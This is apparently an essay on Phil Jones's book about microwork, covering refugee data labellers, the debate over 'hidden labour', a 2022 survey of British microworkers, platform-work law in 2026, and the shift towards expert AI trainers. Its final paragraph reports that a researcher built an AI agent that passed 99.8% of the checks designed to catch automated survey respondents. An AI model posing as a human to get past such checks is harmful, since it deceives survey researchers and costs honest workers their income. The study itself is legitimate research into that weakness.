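The sociologist and computer scientist Milagros Miceli has since supplied some of the detail that Jones lacked. In *‘I hope this isn’t for weapons’*, Miceli (2024) describes meeting Fatma, a 21-year-old from Aleppo, in Sofia in 2019. A data-labelling company had recruited Fatma at the refugee camp where she lived. She divided satellite images into trees, bushes, cars, people, roads and buildings, and thought the architecture and vehicles looked familiar. Her manager said the firm refused military work and that the client made autopilot systems for air transport. The client's website said the same, but added that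 its technology also went into drones, including ones for surveillance.

This is close to what Jones imagined in Shatila, and it is much better evidence because Miceli watched the work and questioned the manager. It supports his point that workers can't find out what they are building, though it doesn't show that Fatma's labels went into a weapon. Fatma at least had an office and a manager, unlike people who pick up tasks on Mechanical Turk.

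Wage data is better for Sama's staff in Nairobi than for people in the camps. In January 2023 Time magazine reported that Sama workers there had taken home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI. Hopeful stories about refugees and technology still appear. *Human-led AI opens tech jobs for refugees* (2026), a feature on the science news site SciDev.Net, suggests that start-ups' platforms could help refugees avoid exploitation.

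### The dispute over "hidden labour"

DigiLabour also asked Jones about the researcher Noopur Raval, who has criticised terms such as "hidden labour" and "ghost workers". One obvious problem is that these terms depend on who is looking. A data worker in Nairobi is hidden from distant customers and reporters but not from her family or landlord, so a writer who sets out to reveal her may end up writing mostly about his own surprise.

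Jones answered that most work under capitalism is hidden, and that he wrote the book to define the concrete conditions of microwork. He added that the platforms' secrecy is aimed less at the public than at the workers.

This is a good answer because it shifts the focus from what shoppers don't know to what workers don't know. A worker is harmed a lot if she can't ask other workers whether a client pays, whereas a shopper in Hackney never having heard of her does little direct harm.

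His journalism fits the answer less well, since much of it is meant to surprise the consumer. He likes to tell how Amazon's Mechanical Turk was named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human player inside. Amazon built its version in 2001 because its software kept failing to recognise product listings, and opened it to the public in 2005. He also calls refugee camps and slums the "hidden abode of automation", a phrase that The Lead later picked up. It echoes Karl Marx, who called the workplace the hidden abode of production, so a Marxist will read it as a claim that most work is hidden, while other readers will probably take it as an exposé.

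Miceli objects to a different term, "microwork", because the prefix makes a skilled job sound trivial. She prefers "data work". Fatma's work on satellite images, in which she had to sort every pixel, supports Miceli's point. But "micro" does describe how the platforms divide and pay for the work, which is what Jones mostly writes about.

### The reviews, and the comparison with *Ghost Work*

ZDNet's *Work Without the Worker, book review* discusses the book alongside three others: *Ghost Work* (2019), by the anthropologist Mary L. Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri; *Behind the Screen* (2019), by Sarah T. Roberts, on content moderators; and *Atlas of AI* (2021), by Kate Crawford. The reviewer thinks earlier books had already documented these workers' lives, and that Jones sets them in a larger global context.

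Gray and Suri coined "ghost work" for jobs that people do while customers believe a machine is doing them. Prospect's *Ghost work is taking over the world* quotes Gray as saying that industries had never so completely sold "contract labour as automation". She and Suri spent years interviewing and surveying workers in the United States and India. They found that many valued the flexible hours and helped one another informally, and they argued that better benefits and better-designed platforms could make the work decent. Jones relies mostly on other people's research and is more interested in why anyone has to accept such work. Gray and Suri's book, *Ghost Work*, is the better guide to what the job is like, but Jones has more to say about why improving the platforms might not be enough.

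The one criticism in ZDNet's review is that Jones leaves out the history of human "computers", the women who did calculations by hand at NASA. The omission is larger than the reviewer suggests, since astronomers were already employing human computers in the eighteenth century.

Katrina Forrester, a political theorist at Harvard, reviewed the book for the London Review of Books in July 2022. She begins with street cleaning, sewers and slaughterhouses, which people depend on but prefer not to think about. She writes that the internet was supposed to be different, but badly paid, repetitive work has proliferated. Like Jones in his reply to Raval, she treats data labelling as a new case of something very old.

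The publisher's page for Jones's *Work Without the Worker* quotes two other admiring critics. Katjo Buissink called the book "striking" in Marx & Philosophy, and John Foster named Jones in Battleground as a leading "post-accelerationist". Left accelerationists, including Srnicek and Williams in their early work, wanted to speed up technology to get beyond capitalism. Jones shares much of their goal but doubts that the machines are as automatic as they look. Publishers select praise, so these quotations don't show what either critic disputed.

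Jacobin's reviewer enjoyed the "rich, cultivated contempt" of the prose and praised the account of why microworkers struggle to organise. But neither Jacobin's reviewer nor ZDNet's questions the book's numbers, which are the easiest part of it to challenge. The first repeats the claim that the average Mechanical Turk worker earns under $2 an hour, and the second repeats the platforms' user totals as if they were counts of active workers.

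In *Digital Utopia*, a review for the Journal of Economic Sociology in Moscow, Martynenko (2022) recommends Jones's book to anyone interested in labour, though she makes some criticisms. She describes microwork as mentally destructive and lists psychological problems among the consequences that Jones analyses. Jones calls the tasks "psychically damaging", yet he told Jacobin that nobody had studied microworkers' mental health. The evidence of harm is strong for content moderators, to whom Facebook agreed to pay $52 million in a 2020 settlement. Jones had no comparable evidence for people who label images, for example by drawing boxes around cars.

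## The 2022 survey of British microworkers and what has happened since

Jones's book had little to say about Britain. He did something about this in *Rise and Grind*, a report that Autonomy published in June 2022. Jones and Muldoon (2022) wanted to know who does microwork in the UK and what they earn. (James Muldoon is a political scientist who was then at the University of Exeter.)

### Who does microwork in Britain

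In January 2022 the researchers posted a questionnaire as a paid task on Clickworker, Mechanical Turk and Prolific, a British platform where people mostly answer academic and consumer surveys. They received 1,189 replies from UK residents and carried out 17 interviews.

Of those who replied, 95% earned less than the minimum wage for this work, and almost two in three earned under £4 an hour. One in five had no other paid work. Almost 30% spent at least half an hour on unpaid activities for every paid hour. Someone in that position who makes £4 in a paid hour earns at most £2.67 an hour once the unpaid time is counted.

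One in three respondents did microwork for an hour a week or less, and only 10% did more than ten hours, according to the University of Exeter's press release about the survey, *Coronavirus pandemic has led to more “microworking”*. Half also had full-time jobs. Over 60% had a degree or similar qualification, but this did not bring them higher pay on the platforms.

*'Neither work nor leisure'* (Muldoon and Apostolidis, 2023) gives separate figures for each platform. Jones is not an author of the paper, but it evidently uses the same survey, since the platforms and the numbers of replies and interviews match.

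| Platform | Replies | Earned under £2 an hour | Earned under £10 a week | Microwork was main income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 510 | 37% | 60% | 9% |
| Clickworker | 505 | 39% | 40% | 11% |
| Mechanical Turk | 174 | 50% | 40% | about 30% |

(The paper doesn't give the 30% figure. It follows, roughly, from the other two platforms' figures and the overall share of 13%.)

With this many replies, chance should move the overall percentages by no more than about three points. The mix of platforms matters more, because nobody knows what share of British microworkers use each one. If the three platforms were weighted equally, the share who rely on microwork would be about 17% instead of 13%. The survey also missed people who use only other platforms, such as Appen. A task posted on a website is more likely to reach people who log in often, so the real population probably includes an even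 larger share of occasional users than the sample does.

The 95% figure is high enough to survive almost any reweighting, but the detailed pay bands deserve less trust. Prolific makes requesters pay a minimum fee, so it is strange that 37% of its workers reported earning under £2 an hour. They may have counted time spent waiting for tasks, or simply guessed. (The researchers' own questionnaire paid £8.53 an hour on average, slightly below the £8.91 minimum wage for people aged 23 and over.)

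The survey is good evidence that microwork pays badly in Britain, but it provides much less evidence about the British people who train AI, because about 43% of the replies came from Prolific, where data labelling is a small part of the work.

### Why badly paid workers were satisfied

Despite the low pay, 59% of respondents were satisfied or very satisfied with microwork. The interviews help explain why, as most interviewees did not consider it real work. One compared it to picking up a phone and going on Facebook. A well-paid engineer enjoyed learning how companies market glasses. Others did tasks while watching football, or to wind down after their main job. Someone who would otherwise be scrolling through a phone tends to compare £2 with earning nothing rather than with the minimum wage.

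The same people also had many complaints. Some had started a survey before the requester decided they were ineligible and paid them nothing. Others found it hard to reach anyone at the platform when something went wrong. These complaints are consistent with the 59% figure, because a person can enjoy a pastime overall and still resent being cheated, and answers to a question about general satisfaction will mostly reflect the enjoyment.

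Satisfaction was lower among people who relied on microwork as their main income or spent more hours on it. It was lowest on Mechanical Turk. The researchers could not interview Mechanical Turk workers because the platform doesn't let workers give out an email address, so the interviews lean towards people who did not depend on the work.

Jones's picture of microwork as a last resort fits perhaps one in eight of these respondents. One in five had no other paid work, but fewer than that depended on microwork. Only 13% said it was their main income, so at least a third of the people without another job must have got more money from another source, such as a pension or benefits, than from microwork. Three-quarters of all respondents got less than a tenth of their income from microwork.

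Jones could reply that people with full-time jobs would not do such badly paid tasks if their wages were decent. The survey gives this some support, since respondents from low-income backgrounds were the most likely to call the money essential, but interviewees mostly talked about using it for extras. Jones's account fits workers abroad better, and Muldoon contrasted the British "side hustle" with the long hours of workers in other countries who need the money to live.

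Judging by the survey, if the minimum wage Jones proposed in 2020 drove the tasks out of Britain, about 13% of respondents would lose their main source of income and most of the others would lose very little.

Interviewees valued being able to choose their hours, but they often used this freedom to fill spare moments with paid tasks. Muldoon and Apostolidis, drawing partly on Kathi Weeks, see this as a sign of how far work has shaped people's idea of free time. The finding is awkward for Autonomy's wider programme, because a shorter working week might give some people more time for microwork.

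### The proposals and the law in late 2026

*Rise and Grind* repeated three of Jones's 2020 proposals: a finder's fee, ratings for requesters and a messaging system for workers, which Jones and Muldoon wanted the law to require on every microwork site. They also called for payment for qualification tests, a right to collective bargaining, and a Fair Microwork Charter setting out best practice.

Fairwork, an Oxford-based project that publishes scores for platforms' working conditions, is the closest thing to a trial of the charter. Howson, Valente and Graham (2022), in *New Fairwork study exposes the precarious working conditions of online work platforms*, reported that most of the 15 platforms they assessed failed to provide fair conditions, and that nearly a third of workers had gone unpaid for completed tasks. According to Startups Magazine, eight platforms made 56 changes between 2023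 and 2025 after talking to Fairwork, including clearer contracts and better ways of settling disputes. Most platforms still fell below Fairwork's minimum standards in 2025. A voluntary charter would probably have similar results, improving conditions at platforms that care about their reputation but changing little elsewhere.

Collective bargaining faces a different problem. Muldoon and Apostolidis found that interviewees liked not having an employer and thought traditional organising did not suit such independent work. Few belonged to online groups for microworkers. A right to bargain would do little for them unless they came to want it, which is one reason to start with messaging.

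Britain's Labour government has promised to consult on a single status of "worker" (CIPD, *Tracking UK law changes under the Employment Rights Act 2025*). Jones proposed something close to this in 2020. But the consultation that opened in October 2026, *Make Work Pay* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), is more modest. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes the single status as a longer-term goal, with employees and workers remaining separate for now.

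Under the new proposals, a tribunal would presume that someone is a worker unless the business proved otherwise. Someone under significant control could count as a worker even if their contract allowed them to send a substitute. A microworker would have a reasonable case, because the requester sets the instructions and time limit and can reject the result. But nobody tells microworkers when to log on, and it is unclear whether their employer would be the platform or each of the many requesters they work for in a month.

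Few microworkers would bring a case alone over the sums involved. Someone who works an hour a week at £4, when the minimum wage is £12.71, is underpaid by about £450 a year. The government is also asking whether the Fair Work Agency, a public enforcement body, should use its powers to get people's status settled. This would help microworkers more than a presumption they never go to court to use. The proposals don't cover tax, so Jones's national insurance charge would need separate legislation. The consultation closes on 8 January 2027, and there is no confirmed date for any change.

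The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 presumes that people are employees if a platform controls their work. It also requires platforms to give workers a private channel to communicate and organise, as Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) explain in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. This channel is very close to the messaging system Jones asked for in 2020.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four of the 27 did so in time (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*). Germany, where Clickworker was founded, had not published a draft. British users of Clickworker will not benefit directly in any case, because the directive protects people who work in the EU.

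The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy*, adopted in June 2026, is the first international treaty on platform work. It covers online tasks and self-employed people, and requires governments to respect the right to collective bargaining. But it guarantees the minimum wage only to people in an employment relationship; governments are asked only to consider extending it to others.

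The treaty could help with wage theft by letting workers ask for a review, with some human involvement, when an automated decision leaves them without money they are due. This could cover the rule that pays only workers who gave the majority answer. But a platform whose terms let requesters reject work could argue that no money is due for a rejected task. The treaty also doesn't require platforms to reveal who the client is, and it requires governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. It takes effect a year after two countries ratify it, so it cannot bind anyone before June 2027.

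### From labelling images to training chatbots

In August 2026, Autonomy's staff page still listed Jones as a member of its digital hub, and the only publication it named was the 2021 book. Muldoon now leads the think tank's digital research. He continued to write about the human labour behind AI in the book *Feeding the Machine* (2024), co-written with Mark Graham and Callum Cant.

The industry has changed a good deal since Jones described it. In 2021 he expected the work to stay cheap and insecure, and thought companies would need it until someone built general AI.

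Low-paid piecework continued in 2025. AFP (2025) spoke to Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín, Colombia, who worked for five labelling platforms and earned between 5 and 25 US cents a task. AFP valued the data-labelling business at $3.8 billion in 2024, with a forecast that it would grow to more than $17 billion. That growth doesn't necessarily mean more work for people like Fuentes, because AI companies have also begun to buy much more expensive labour.

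Chatbot developers want people who can write model answers, rank a system's replies and spot mistakes in code, law or medicine. Scale AI, which began with data labelling, moved into this work and runs a platform for it called Outlier. Mercor, a start-up that recruits graduates and professionals as AI trainers, said in 2025 that it paid them $85 an hour on average, while the typical Mechanical Turk worker in the 2014–2017 data earned about $2 an hour.

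Jones's theory of a surplus population does not explain the $85. A company that needs a radiologist to check medical answers can't replace her with any of the millions of people looking for odd jobs. His account of insecurity has held up better, since much of this work is temporary contracting that can end suddenly. In November 2025 Mercor ended a project on which it had about 5,000 contractors, who were earning $21 an hour, and offered them similar work at $16. The industry has also had pay disputes. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports an accusation of wage theft against Scale AI, which was seeking a valuation of $25 billion in 2025.

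There is decent evidence that AI can now replace people in some simple labelling work. In 2023 the political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi and two colleagues had ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk workers sort tweets and news articles by topic and opinion. ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than the workers, and it cost less than a third of a cent per label, roughly a thirtieth of their price. Models have improved enormously since. If a technology spreads when it costs less than people, as Jones argues, much of this work should already have gone.

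Elon Musk's xAI moved in that direction in September 2025, when it laid off about 500 general data annotators and said it would expand its team of specialist trainers tenfold. That fits Jones's warning that workers were training their replacements. But one company's layoffs and one experiment don't show how much paid labelling has disappeared overall, and Fuentes was still finding tasks a month later. Jones was probably wrong to expect a single point at which companies would stop needing people, because AI can now do simple tasks while companies pay more for people who can do the hard ones.

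People who answer surveys, as most on Prolific do, are in a different position. Researchers who want to know what people think can't simply replace them with a model, but dishonest workers can have a model answer for them. In November 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood reported that an AI agent he had built passed 99.8% of the checks meant to catch careless or automated respondents. If clients can no longer tell who is human, they may stop buying online surveys or demand much stricter proof of identity, and honest workers could lose income.
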